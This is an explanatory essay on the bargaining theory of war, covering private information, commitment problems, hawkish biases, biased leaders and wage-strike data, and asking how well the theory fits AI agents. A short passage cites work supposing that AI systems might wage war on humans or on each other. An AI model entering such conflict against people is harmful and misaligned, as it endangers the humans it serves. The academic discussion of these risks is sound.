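# Does the bargaining theory of war fit advanced AI agents better than it fits humans?

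## What does the bargaining theory of war say, and what does it assume about those who fight?

The bargaining theory of war, developed in political science and economics, treats war as a failed negotiation. Two sides want the same thing, such as a stretch of land. They can divide it by agreement or fight over it, but fighting destroys part of it. The theory is meant to explain why they sometimes fight anyway. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces the approach at least as far back as the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that most conflicts are essentially bargaining situations. Political scientists have since developed that idea into a family of mathematical models.

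The parties in these models are rational, meaning that they know what they want, judge the odds as well as their information allows, and choose accordingly. Human leaders are often less rational than this, and a state consists of many people rather than a single decision-maker. Some writers therefore expect the theory to fit AI agents better than the governments it was devised for.

Here, an AI agent means software built around a language model, which is a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and solve problems. The model becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The program describes a situation in text, the model writes out an action (such as making an offer, running some code, or moving a unit in a war game), and the program carries out the action and reports the result. Any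 preferences the agent has normally come from its training and instructions, not from a table written by developers, so researchers have to find out by experiment how closely it resembles the parties in the theory.

### The bargaining range

The modern theory starts from a puzzle that the political scientist James Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which is why wars recur even though they use up lives and money. Fearon argued that both sides would do better to agree to the final settlement without fighting and keep what the war would consume. This holds even when a war is profitable, so it isn't enough to say, as many scholars did, that leaders fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. Both sides know before the war that fighting will be wasteful, so to explain a war, we have to identify what prevented them from making the deal in advance.

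Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p* and B wins it with probability 1 − *p*. War costs A an amount *c*<sub>A</sub> and B an amount *c*<sub>B</sub>, in the same units as the prize. On average, A gets *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and B gets 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>. A will accept any share larger than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub>. B will accept any deal that leaves it more than 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so A's share must be below *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both sides prefer any division between those two points to war. This set of divisions is called the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so the range exists as long as fighting costs anything.

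Suppose A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. A expects 0.5 from war and B expects 0.25, so both would rather settle on any share for A between 0.5 and 0.75 than fight. If they settle on 0.6, A's average share from war before costs, A is better off by 0.1 and B by 0.15 than if they fought.

The costs in this sum are measured relative to the stakes, so *c* reflects a side's resolve as much as the damage it expects. A side that cares intensely about the prize has a low *c* even if it expects heavy casualties.

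Slantchev (2014) points out in the lecture notes *National Security Strategy* that the derivation does not depend on the existing border. If B holds less than it could expect from war, B will threaten to fight, A will prefer to concede, and the border will move without a war. Even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were sure to win at a cost of 0.1, it would still accept any share above 0.9, and B might keep the rest. Slantchev also notes that the theory assumes peace is free. If the two sides must pay for large armies year after year to maintain a settlement, peace can cost more than war, and the range of settlements that both prefer to war may vanish.

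The absence of a world government permits war, but by itself it does not explain why two governments would pass up a deal that both prefer to war. Hostility and the hope of gain do not explain it either. Fearon concluded that rational parties could fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range for three reasons: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

### The gamble on a hidden cost

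A private information problem arises when each side knows things about its own strength or resolve that it has reason to hide or misstate. Suppose A's chance of winning stays at 0.6 and its cost of war at 0.1, but B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

A low-cost B will concede at most 0.65 of the prize, and a high-cost B will concede up to 0.9. A's best demand is therefore either 0.65 or 0.9. If A demands 0.65, B accepts whether its cost is low or high, and A gets 0.65 for certain. If A demands 0.9, a high-cost B accepts, but a low-cost B fights, and A gets only its war value of 0.5. If *h* is the probability that B's cost is high, demanding 0.9 is worth 0.9*h* + 0.5(1 − *h*) on average, which exceeds 0.65 when *h* is above 0.375.

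If *h* is 0.4, demanding 0.9 brings A an average of 0.66, slightly more than the safe 0.65, but leads to war 60% of the time. A accepts the expected destruction of 0.09 of the prize to gain an average of 0.01 for itself. This is not a mistake, since A's beliefs match its evidence and its arithmetic is right. If A feared war more, so that war cost it 0.3, the higher demand would beat the safe one only when *h* exceeded about 0.58. In Fearon's general version of this game, where B's cost can take any value in a range, A's best demand always carries some risk of war once A's own cost is low enough.

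A cannot learn B's cost by asking, because B would answer "low" whether its cost was low or high. A high-cost B would lie because the answer, if A believed it, would shrink the demand from 0.9 to 0.65. Fearon proves that statements B can make without penalty change neither the demand nor the risk of war, so long as A does not choose its demand at random. He finds the same pattern in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

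A signal can carry information if sending it is so burdensome or risky that a less resolute party would not send it. Mobilising troops is the usual example. But much of what would deter a less resolute party is the danger of war that mobilising creates, so a signal meant to prevent a war may start one. Sometimes a side also wants to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at even. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate by explaining how it meant to win, because the explanation would have spoiled the plan.

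*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) gives an example which suggests that the result does not depend on the take-it-or-leave-it demand. A is equally likely to be strong, and win three wars in four, or weak, and win one in four. An agreement that always prevents war has to give a strong A at least three quarters of the prize minus its cost of fighting. A weak A can pass itself off as strong, so it must receive as much. That leaves B with at most a quarter of the prize plus A's cost of fighting. But B does not know whether A is strong or weak, so it can expect to win a war half the time. If war costs each side less than an eighth of the prize, B does better to fight, whatever the order of offers.

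### Deals that nobody can enforce

A commitment problem arises when both parties prefer a deal to war but cannot make it binding, and it can arise even if neither is hiding anything. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings do not help, because whoever is betrayed dies and cannot retaliate.

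The same thing can happen to states when it pays to strike first. If war still costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, and A wins with probability 0.75 when it attacks by surprise but only 0.45 when B does, then A will hold back only for a share of at least 0.65, and B only if A's share is 0.6 or less. No division satisfies both, although many would leave both better off than a war if someone could enforce them. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every division on their own, and thinks they more often narrow the range of acceptable divisions and so make other problems worse. A commitment problem also arises when one side expects to grow stronger and cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength.

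Fearon's third explanation was that some prizes, such as the Spanish throne, cannot be divided. He thought this logically sound but rarely important, because parties can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. They can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have apparently done with construction contracts.

Powell went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. If A and B fight over an object that cannot be split, with the odds and costs of the first example, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B on average. They could instead hold a lottery that awards the object to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4. This avoids the costs of war, so the lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, and both prefer it. But if B loses the draw, it has nothing, while a war would still be worth 0.25 to it, so it has a strong reason to reject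 the result. A would likewise have reason to reject it if it lost. The parties have no way to bind themselves to the outcome, which is a commitment problem.

Powell compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, Clifton (2020) replaces the lottery with a simulated war. Two countries that trust the same simulator could run it once to decide who gets the territory, but this too works only if the loser accepts the result.

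Powell's argument is persuasive, and it leaves private information and commitment problems as the two basic mechanisms. Others have since added more by relaxing assumptions that Fearon kept fixed.

### What the parties have to be like

The results above depend on six assumptions about the parties and their situation.

- Preferences are stable. Each party is an expected utility maximiser, meaning that it ranks its options by the probability-weighted value of their outcomes, and the ranking does not change with mood or with the wording of the question. It must also regard war as a cost. Jackson and Morelli warn that any act at all can look rational if the analyst may decide afterwards that the agent enjoyed it, so the analyst has to specify the payoffs on independent grounds.

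- Beliefs are unbiased. Suppose two sides are dividing $100, a war would cost each of them $20, and each is certain it would win. Each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon follows the economist John Harsanyi in holding that rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate, so that a clash of this kind must come either from private information or from some failure of reasoning. Jackson and Morelli use a looser definition, under which a party is rational if it does its best given its beliefs, accurate or not. On the looser reading a leader with a hawkish bias, a systematic error that makes force look more attractive than the evidence warrants, still counts as rational. The stricter reading is the useful one for comparing humans with machines, because the looser one would let nearly everybody pass.

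- The parties have no taste for risk. They are risk-neutral, valuing a gamble at its average payoff, or risk-averse, valuing it below that. A risk-seeking party values it above the average, which narrows the room for a deal.

- They solve the game by backward induction and play an equilibrium. In the gamble, A worked out what each kind of B would do with each demand, and only then chose its own. That is backward induction: finding the best last move first and working back to the start. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is the best reply to the others. Individual rationality does not guarantee one, as Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Two drivers heading for each other may each think it likely enough that the other will swerve, and each may be reasonable in thinking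 so. The result is a crash that appears in no equilibrium of complete and correct expectations. Clifton counts such miscoordination as a further cause of conflict.

- Each side is a unitary actor, one that decides as a single agent and itself bears the costs and gains of its decisions. Fearon put the alternative aside, while calling it very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli bring it back in, adding to his three explanations the agency problem, a gap between the interests of those who decide and those on whose behalf they do so. A ruler who keeps the spoils while others do the dying may find no peace offer good enough. They also add disputes among many parties, where any settlement may leave some coalition with a reason to overturn it.

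- The power to commit is limited. This one describes the surroundings more than the mind. Give the gunslingers a sheriff and their problem disappears, though they have not become any more rational.

The effect of a failed assumption depends on which one it is. Without stable preferences or a unitary actor, it is unclear how a party values war, so the bargaining range is not well defined. If beliefs are biased, the true range still exists, but the parties may not see it. By contrast, if the last assumption fails because the parties can bind themselves, one of the two main explanations of war no longer applies.

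### Three senses of "fit"

The claim that the theory fits AI agents better than humans can mean at least three things. It can mean that the agents meet the theory's assumptions, such as stable preferences and unbiased beliefs. It can mean that the agents fight for the reasons the theory gives, private information or commitment problems, rather than out of anger or because of a mistake in reasoning. Or it can mean that the theory's predictions about the agents come true.

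An agent might follow crude rules of thumb and still behave, in most disputes, much as a careful calculator would. The theory would then predict the agent's behavior well but misdescribe how it decides. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about how much that matters. In *Useful Fiction or Miracle Maker*, MacDonald (2003) finds two rival positions beneath the arguments for rational choice theory. Instrumentalists hold that unrealistic assumptions do no harm if the predictions are good, while scientific realists want the theory to describe processes that actually operate. The realists have a practical point about AI agents, since a rule of thumb that imitates calculation in familiar disputes may stop doing so in a new one. Clifton's 2020 agenda similarly cautions that some AI systems may be governed by a complex network of heuristics that no utility function would easily capture.

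The third sense is weaker than it looks. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if private information causes wars, nobody can predict individual wars, even with a perfect theory. In the gamble with *h* at 0.4, an observer who knows everything A knows can predict that A will demand 0.9. Whether war follows depends on B's cost, which the observer cannot see. If there were a visible sign of that cost, A would have seen it too and adjusted the demand. Gartzke compares this to poker, which would be pointless if the players could see one another's cards. Good predictions therefore have to be about patterns. For example, demands should rise as it becomes more likely that war would be costly for the opponent. Jackson and Morelli predict that wars that begin over hidden strength should tend to be shorter than wars over unenforceable deals, because fighting reveals who is strong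 but does not make promises binding.

Unlike historians, experimenters can set B's cost in a laboratory game, hide it from A, and run the same dispute hundreds of times.

A good fit does not imply peace in any of the three senses. The A that demanded 0.9 satisfied every assumption on the list and went to war in six cases out of ten. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence and concludes that war may occur even if both sides play their best strategies. Clifton takes a similar view of conflict among AI systems, which might do themselves great harm by fighting, however capable they were. A bad fit need not mean war either. An agent that proposed an even split in every dispute, whatever the odds or its beliefs about its opponent, would have kept the peace in the gamble. The theory would describe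 that agent badly, because an A that reasoned as the theory requires would never have asked for less than 0.65.

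## How well does the theory explain wars between human states?

Political scientists have applied the bargaining theory to human wars for three decades, and that record is the baseline for judging whether it fits AI agents better. The theory explains broad patterns in war well, such as why some wars end quickly and others continue until one side collapses. It is worse at explaining the decisions of the people who choose to fight, because they misjudge threats and offers in ways the theory leaves out and often don't suffer for the wars they choose.

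### How long wars last

*Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2003) reviews work that treats a war's start, fighting, settlement and aftermath as one long negotiation. On this view, part of what battles do is reveal who was bluffing. A side that overrated its army discovers its mistake and lowers its demands, and the war ends when both sides see a settlement they prefer to more fighting.

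Fighting does much less to solve a commitment problem. In Gartzke's example, A attacks B because B is growing stronger. If the first campaign cripples B, A becomes the rising side, and B has no reason to trust A's promises. The war may not end until one side is unable to go on. Gartzke concluded that such wars should be intense but rare, because both sides can foresee how bad they would be and will concede a great deal to avoid them.

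Weisiger (2013) found much the same pattern of severity in *Logics of War*, which combines statistics on wars between states with case studies. The longest and most destructive wars tended to come from commitment problems, while those caused by hidden information tended to stay limited. This pattern is probably the best evidence for the theory, because it isn't obvious why an explanation based on anger or stupidity would predict it.

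The theory does less well at explaining what happens during a war. Fearon (2007) pointed out in *Fighting rather than Bargaining* that virtually all wars include long periods in which the two sides fight and make no serious offers. He explains this with a model of a government facing rebels of unknown strength. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and a government that cannot commit to its offer will then offer less. Weak rebels therefore have reason to refuse, so the government can no longer use its offers to tell weak rebels from strong ones. Slantchev (2003) showed in *The Power to Hurt* that costly fighting can be an equilibrium even when both sides know everything about each other. Many settlements are possible, and each side may keep fighting because it fears that giving in early would leave it with one of the worst.

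The sociologist Michael Mann is far more critical. In a historical survey for New Left Review, he reports that most European rulers who started wars between 1400 and 1940 lost them. In 19th-century Latin America, the states that started wars lost six and won two, and all eight leaders responsible fell from office. A ruler who loses a war was not necessarily irrational to start it, since a side with a 40% chance of winning may reasonably fight if the alternative is to give up nearly everything. But it is hard to believe that all eight leaders judged their prospects correctly, and Mann's explanation is that rulers tend to be overconfident, ideological or quick to take offence.

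### Seven hawkish biases

In *Why Hawks Win* (2007), Kahneman and Renshon listed biases from 40 years of psychological research and reported that all of them favoured hawks. They argued that when a leader hears conflicting advice from a hawk and a dove, these biases make the hawk more persuasive than the evidence warrants. In *Hawkish Biases* (2009), they set out seven of them. The effects of these biases are easiest to see in the earlier example, where A wins with probability 0.6, fighting reduces A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by 0.15, and the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.75 of the prize for A.

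- Positive illusions. People overrate their abilities, their control over events and their prospects. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better teachers than the average at their institution. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.55, A will insist on at least 0.65 and B will let A have no more than 0.6, so they find no deal.

- The fundamental attribution error. People explain what others do by their character and underrate the situation. In a well-known experiment, participants read essays for and against Fidel Castro and took them as evidence of the writers' real opinions, even when they knew that the writers had had no choice of side. In a conflict, a rival's threats seem to show its nature, while its concessions seem forced. A may therefore conclude that B would break any deal, and see a commitment problem where none exists.

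- The illusion of transparency. People overestimate how visible their thoughts are to others, and negotiators overestimate how well the other side understands what they want. A state that means no harm will therefore do too little to prove it, and a private information problem that it could have reduced will persist.

- Loss aversion. Losses weigh more than equal gains. In a classroom experiment, students who owned a coffee mug valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. Each side in a negotiation counts its own concessions as losses and the other side's as gains, so an even exchange looks unfair to both and the range narrows.

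- Risk seeking in losses. Most people prefer a 90% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $890, although the gamble costs $900 on average. If every deal on offer looks like a loss to B, it may value war above the average payoff. If B values war at 0.35 instead of 0.25, the top of the range falls from 0.75 to 0.65.

- Pseudo-certainty. People treat an outcome as certain when it is certain only if something else happens first. In one experiment, players had a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and had to choose in advance between a sure $30 there and an 80% chance of $45. Of these, 74% chose the $30. When the same odds came in a single step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, 58% chose the $45. Land that would help in a war has that value only if war comes. A leader who forgets the "if" will ask too much for it, and will overlook the possibility that giving it up makes war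 less likely.

- Reactive devaluation. People think less of an offer because a rival made it. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan lower when they believed that it came from the Palestinians. A division inside the range can therefore become unacceptable as soon as the other side proposes it.

In the bargaining model, bias eliminates the range of deals both sides would accept only when the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100% plus their combined costs. The higher those costs, the more bias it takes to cause a war. The combined costs in the example are 0.25, so estimates adding up to 120% would still leave a narrow range. Kahneman and Renshon write that wars generally occur when the estimates add up to more than 100%, but that threshold is too low.

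Loss aversion is also less clearly hawkish than the list suggests. The main evidence for it is that most people refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $200. A leader who felt the same way about territory would refuse many wars that a risk-neutral leader would fight. Loss aversion is most dangerous when both sides think they already own the same land. Kahneman and Renshon think this is common after a conquest, because people get used to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly.

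Most of this evidence comes from experiments unrelated to conflict. One exception is a war game that Johnson, McDermott and colleagues ran in 2006 with participants from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before playing, the participants ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds, they divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash, and chose whether to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. They were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, though the effect was statistically significant only for men. This correlation could partly reflect a third trait, such as a taste for competition, that produces both confidence and aggression.

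Critics also questioned whether the biases all favor hawks. *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (Opinio Juris, 2007) reported the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves show them as often as hawks do. Kahneman and Renshon partly concede this. They accept that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations as well as about war, and that many politicians in the 1930s excused Hitler's actions as a response to Germany's situation when they should have blamed his character. They also admit that nobody can prove that a bias caused any particular decision. Renshon told Hodder (*Willing to War*, 2007) that he did not think biases were the main explanation for decisions to go to war.

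### Do committees and careful thought help?

Presidents and prime ministers usually decide on war with advisers, but the advisers may not correct their biases. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer et al., 2022) reports three large experiments on tendencies such as reactive devaluation, risk seeking in losses and the intentionality bias, which is a readiness to assume that harm was deliberate. Groups were just as biased as individuals, and neither having a hierarchy nor deciding as equals significantly reduced the bias. Diverse groups did no better than homogeneous ones and were slightly more likely to end in disagreement.

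Real governments may do somewhat better than experimental groups, which lack a cabinet's staff and experience. But they may also do worse, because the people who made a failing decision are often still in charge. Kahneman and Renshon cite evidence that this makes groups more likely to put more resources into a lost cause.

The evidence on careful thought is mixed. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer, 2025) combined an experiment under time pressure with a survey of thinking styles and an analysis of texts by American foreign policy elites in the Cold War. It found that support for deterrence goes with intuition, while support for diplomacy goes with analytical thought. This is awkward for the theory, since scholars usually present deterrence as a model of rational calculation. But in an earlier experiment that Kahneman and Renshon describe, people who spent several minutes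 imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them, and more confident in their own mistaken judgements. The effect probably depends on what people think about, so anyone who looks for the same biases in language models will have to distinguish thinking about a rival's intentions from estimating the losses from a war.

### Can bias be written into the theory?

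Rationalists' simplest reply is that much of this already fits the theory. They can model a biased leader as one who disagrees with the other side about the odds, as in the example above where A's estimate was 0.75 and B's was 0.55. The political scientists Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a similar model, in which the two sides start with different beliefs about the nature of the war and fight until experience brings those beliefs closer together.

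Bargaining theory can treat positive illusions, such as a leader's overconfidence about winning, as mistaken beliefs while keeping the result that fighting ends as beliefs converge. This approach works less well for reactive devaluation, where a party values a deal differently depending on who proposed it and so has no stable ranking of outcomes to put into the model. As with payoffs, the analyst needs independent evidence of what the leaders believed.

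Private information also cannot always replace bias as an explanation for war. In *Mutual Optimism and War*, Fey and Ramsay (2007) considered two rational parties who start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have privately learned. They proved that the expectation on both sides of doing well cannot lead to war if either side can prevent it by accepting a known settlement.

Suppose either side can insist on an even split, so that war happens only if both choose it, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Each side has a private report on its own army, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the reports match, each side has an even chance of winning. If only one is good, that side wins with probability 0.8. A side with a good report therefore puts its chance of winning at 0.65, the average of 0.5 and 0.8. If both reports are good, war seems to be worth 0.6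 to each side, more than the 0.5 it would get from an even split.

But a B with a bad report would never choose war. If B does choose it, B's report must be good, so the odds are even and war is worth only 0.45 to A. A should therefore accept the split, and by the same reasoning, so should B. Before deciding, a rational party lowers its estimate of its own chances to account for the other side's willingness to fight.

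In *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), Slantchev and Tarar replied that the proof depends on the assumption that either side can impose peace. In many crises, one side makes a demand and the other can have peace only by meeting it, as in the gamble on B's hidden cost. That seems right, so the private information problem remains. Fey and Ramsay's result still matters when both governments expected to win and either could have kept the peace on known terms. In those cases, at least one government probably failed to ask why the other was so willing to fight.

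### Leaders who gain more than their countries

States are also not unitary actors, but the theory can accommodate this more easily, because each leader can still be perfectly rational. *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A general who would keep 3% of the spoils but bear 1% of the losses has a bias of 3. A leader whose interests match the country's has a bias of 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

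In one of their examples, two countries with wealth of 100 each are evenly matched. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the winner takes 40 from the loser. Each country is equally likely to gain or lose the 40, so on average war leaves each 10 poorer. An unbiased leader would not attack, and would pay up to 10 to prevent an attack.

For a leader with a bias of 3, the average gain of 20 counts as 60, and the average loss is 30 (10 from destruction and 20 from the risk of defeat), so war is worth 30. A payment also counts triple, so 10 is just enough to buy peace. An unbiased neighbour will pay at most 10, which shrinks the bargaining range to a single point. If the neighbour has a bias of even 1.2, it will pay at most 6 and war follows, although that neighbour would never have started one. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can stop it.

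Nobody in this example is misinformed, and the countries can enforce any treaty they sign. Without enforcement, a payment meant to prevent war can fail because it strengthens the aggressor. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 10 raises the aggressor's chance of winning from a half to three quarters, and the aggressor attacks anyway. A payment of 8 barely changes the odds and prevents the war.

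Citizens may even want a biased leader. In the first example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased neighbour without a fight. But circumstances can change after the leader is chosen. If the spoils of war turn out to be 60 instead of 40, the same leader will want nearly 17 to stay at peace, the neighbour will still pay only 10, and the countries will fight. Jackson and Morelli conclude that enforceable treaties can indirectly cause wars by making it profitable to appoint an aggressive negotiator. *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, which later extended their model to long-lived leaders, finds that a country able to select its leader will always select one biased towards war. Anyone choosing an AI agent to bargain for them could also be tempted to choose a biased one.

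### What would count as a test?

Gartzke argues that private information makes individual wars unpredictable. If the participants could not see the deciding factor, then a historian studying in detail why one crisis led to war and another did not is a little like someone studying why a coin came up heads. Gartzke hoped that statistics would do better, and calculated that states meeting the conditions for war should fight about half the time.

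*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) showed that this figure was wrong. In Gartzke's example, two evenly matched states dispute a prize of 100, war costs A 20, and B's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum. If the maximum is 40, A's best demand leads to war 25% of the time. If the maximum is 100, it leads to war 40% of the time. A researcher who cannot measure these costs doesn't know which rate would confirm the theory. Comparing groups of states is also risky, because states with high costs may tend to face different kinds of opponents.

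Political bias should be easier to test, since it causes war even when everybody can see it. Jackson and Morelli show that two unbiased countries will never fight if they can make payments and enforce treaties, and they suggest this helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other. But regime type is a crude measure of what a leader stands to gain, and in their model two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still go to war. Mann, however, argues that representative democracies have been no less likely than other states to go to war, even with other democracies, if the count includes their colonial wars against indigenous peoples who governed themselves by direct democracy.

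## Do skilled and experienced bargainers avoid costly disputes?

Most leaders rarely go to war, so one who misjudges a war may simply lack practice. Labor negotiations are better evidence of what practice can do. A union and a firm bargain again every few years, often through professional negotiators, and courts enforce the contract they sign. Yet some negotiations end in a strike or a lockout, in which the employer refuses to let the workers work. In either case, the firm usually loses output and the workers lose pay.

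Large work stoppages are now uncommon in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) lists 30 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers that began in 2025, involving 306,800 workers. The average since 2006 is 17.8 a year, and the peak was 470 in 1952. These figures include lockouts, but lockouts are rare enough that the total is close to a count of strikes, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025*.

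The fall since 1952 is weak evidence that bargainers have become more skilled, because unions now represent a much smaller share of American workers. The share of negotiations that lead to a strike is a better measure. Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining* (1992) covers 5,002 American contract negotiations between 1970 and 1989, each involving at least 1,000 workers, and about 10% of them led to a strike. Experienced bargainers therefore usually avoid strikes, but that is still a high failure rate for professional negotiators.

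### The Hicks paradox

Economists were puzzled by strikes long before Fearon wrote about war. If a theory predicted when a strike would happen and how it would end, the union and the firm could use it to agree on that outcome without the cost of a strike, and the prediction would be wrong. Economists call this the Hicks paradox, after John Hicks, who wrote about industrial disputes in *The Theory of Wages* (1932). The economist John Kennan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why are there strikes?* (2007), gives it as the main reason economists have no commonly accepted theory of strikes.

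Hicks blamed most strikes on faulty negotiation, writing that "adequate knowledge will always make a settlement possible" (quoted in Ashenfelter and Johnson 1969). If he was right, better negotiators should have fewer strikes. But he also thought that some strikes were inevitable, because employers may stop taking a union's threats seriously if it never strikes. That gives experienced bargainers a reason to fight that beginners lack. A union that expects to face the same firm ten more times has more to gain from a reputation for toughness than one that will never face the firm again.

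In the 1963 edition of his chapter *The Theory of Industrial Disputes*, Hicks also argued that the more control union leaders have over their members, the easier it is for employers to reach binding agreements with them, and the less likely strikes become. This control makes the union more like a unitary actor.

The usual explanation for the paradox is private information, as in Gartzke's argument about why nobody can predict individual wars. In wage bargaining, the private information is usually how much the firm can afford to pay.

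### Paying to be believed

Suppose a day's labor is worth $200 to a prosperous firm and $160 to a struggling one, and only the firm knows which it is. If the union knew too, the union and the firm would split the value evenly, so the wage would be $100 or $80. The union cannot find out by asking, as with B's cost of war.

Suppose the contract covers one year and a strike stops both production and pay. The union first demands $100 and lowers its demand to $80 only after a two-month strike. A prosperous firm that pays $100 immediately keeps $100 a day for the whole year. If it waited for the lower wage, it would keep $120 a day for ten months, which is the same total, so it gains nothing from a strike. A struggling firm that pays $100 immediately keeps only $60 a day. If it waits, it keeps $80 a day for ten months, or about $67 a day averaged over the year, so it lets the strike happen.

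The struggling firm and its workers would both be better off if they signed for $80 on the first day. But a union that offered $80 on the first day would also get only $80 from a prosperous firm. In this example, the union earns more on average by risking a strike whenever the chance that the firm is prosperous is above 40%. The union is taking the same kind of gamble that A took over B's hidden cost of war, except that the union can lower its demand as the dispute goes on.

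The strike conveys information only if something keeps the union from cutting its demand too early. Once the firm has turned down $100, the union knows that the firm is struggling and would like to lower its demand to $80 straight away. But if prosperous firms expected that, they would turn down $100 too. Cramton and Tracy get around this problem by assuming that a side cannot revise its offer until the other side responds, and they acknowledge that critics have objected to this assumption.

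Economists have built several versions of this explanation. In screening models, the union lowers its demand over time, and more profitable firms accept earlier. In signalling models, the firm shows that it is unprofitable by holding out. In attrition models, each side waits for the other to give in. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, derived each type's predictions about how often strikes happen, how long they last, how quickly they settle and what wages result. They compared these predictions with evidence from Canada and the United States.

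The easiest prediction to test is that longer strikes should end in lower wages, because the firms that hold out longest can afford to pay the least. McConnell (1989), in *Strikes, Wages, and Private Information*, found that in a large sample of American contracts, wages adjusted for inflation were about 3% lower after a 100-day strike. But Cramton and Tracy report that in 1990 David Card found no such decline in Canadian data.

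Even the American result is inconclusive, because a rival theory also predicts it. In Ashenfelter and Johnson's model, union leaders want to stay in office and see the union grow. If the members expect more than the firm will pay, leaders who recommend a realistic offer may be accused of selling out, so they may prefer to call a strike. As the strike goes on, the members lower their expectations and eventually accept what the leaders could have got them at the start. This agency problem also makes wage demands fall over time. McConnell's finding suggests that someone learns during a strike, but it could be the union learning about the firm or the members learning what their leaders already knew.

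*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* proves that a fully rational union and firm can go through several rounds of strikes in equilibrium before they agree, even when both have complete information. The paper extends the point to tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general. Its result resembles Slantchev's finding that fighting can be an equilibrium between fully informed states. This explanation is harder to test than the private information account because it gives little reason to expect strikes in one negotiation rather than another.

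### Holding out instead of striking

Counting only strikes misses most of the disputes in Cramton and Tracy's data on American labor negotiations. When a contract expires, workers can stay on the job under the old terms while talks continue, which Cramton and Tracy call a holdout. Holdouts occurred in 47% of the negotiations, strikes in 10%, and lockouts in 0.4%. So 57% of negotiations led to a dispute, and more than four in five of those disputes were holdouts, which are milder than strikes or lockouts.

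Deadlines matter. Leaving aside contracts that the parties renegotiated early, only 12% of cases settled before the old contract expired. Of the remaining cases, 15% settled on the day of expiry, and 24% of those still open settled the day after, but within a week the daily settlement rate had dropped to about 2%. The median holdout lasted 32 days and the median strike 27.

A holdout still has costs. Workers may "work to rule", doing only what the expired contract requires, and customers may avoid a firm that could soon face a strike. Cramton and Tracy assume in their calculations that a holdout cuts productivity by 6% and a strike by 25%.

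When its old wage is low, the union has a reason to strike, even though a strike is more expensive than a holdout, because its members stay on the old wage during a holdout. Suppose that the workers' labor is worth 1 to the firm on average, and that they could earn 0.35 elsewhere during a strike. With Cramton and Tracy's other figures, the union strikes if its current wage is below about 0.44. A union whose members earn 0.46 would hold out, but if inflation cut their real wage to 0.43, it would strike. This fits the evidence fairly well, since strikes are more common after real wages have fallen and when unemployment is low. The number of strikes also varies much more from year to year than the number of disputes, which suggests that economic conditions mainly affect which kind of dispute occurs, rather than whether one occurs.

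Surprisingly, the cost of a dispute in the model has no effect on how often disputes occur or how long they last. A firm keeps waiting until another day would cost it as much as it would gain from a lower wage. If a strike is 100 times as costly as a holdout, wages also fall 100 times as fast during the strike, so the firm waits just as long. This result depends on the assumption that a dispute destroys the same fraction of output whether the firm is prosperous or struggling.

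How much the union knows does matter in the model. If the union knows the value of its members' labor to the firm to within 7%, the model predicts disputes in 52% of negotiations, with an average length of 32 days. In the actual negotiations, 57% led to disputes, with a median length of 37 days. Cramton and Tracy could adjust only one number, the degree of uncertainty, so matching both figures is evidence for the model.

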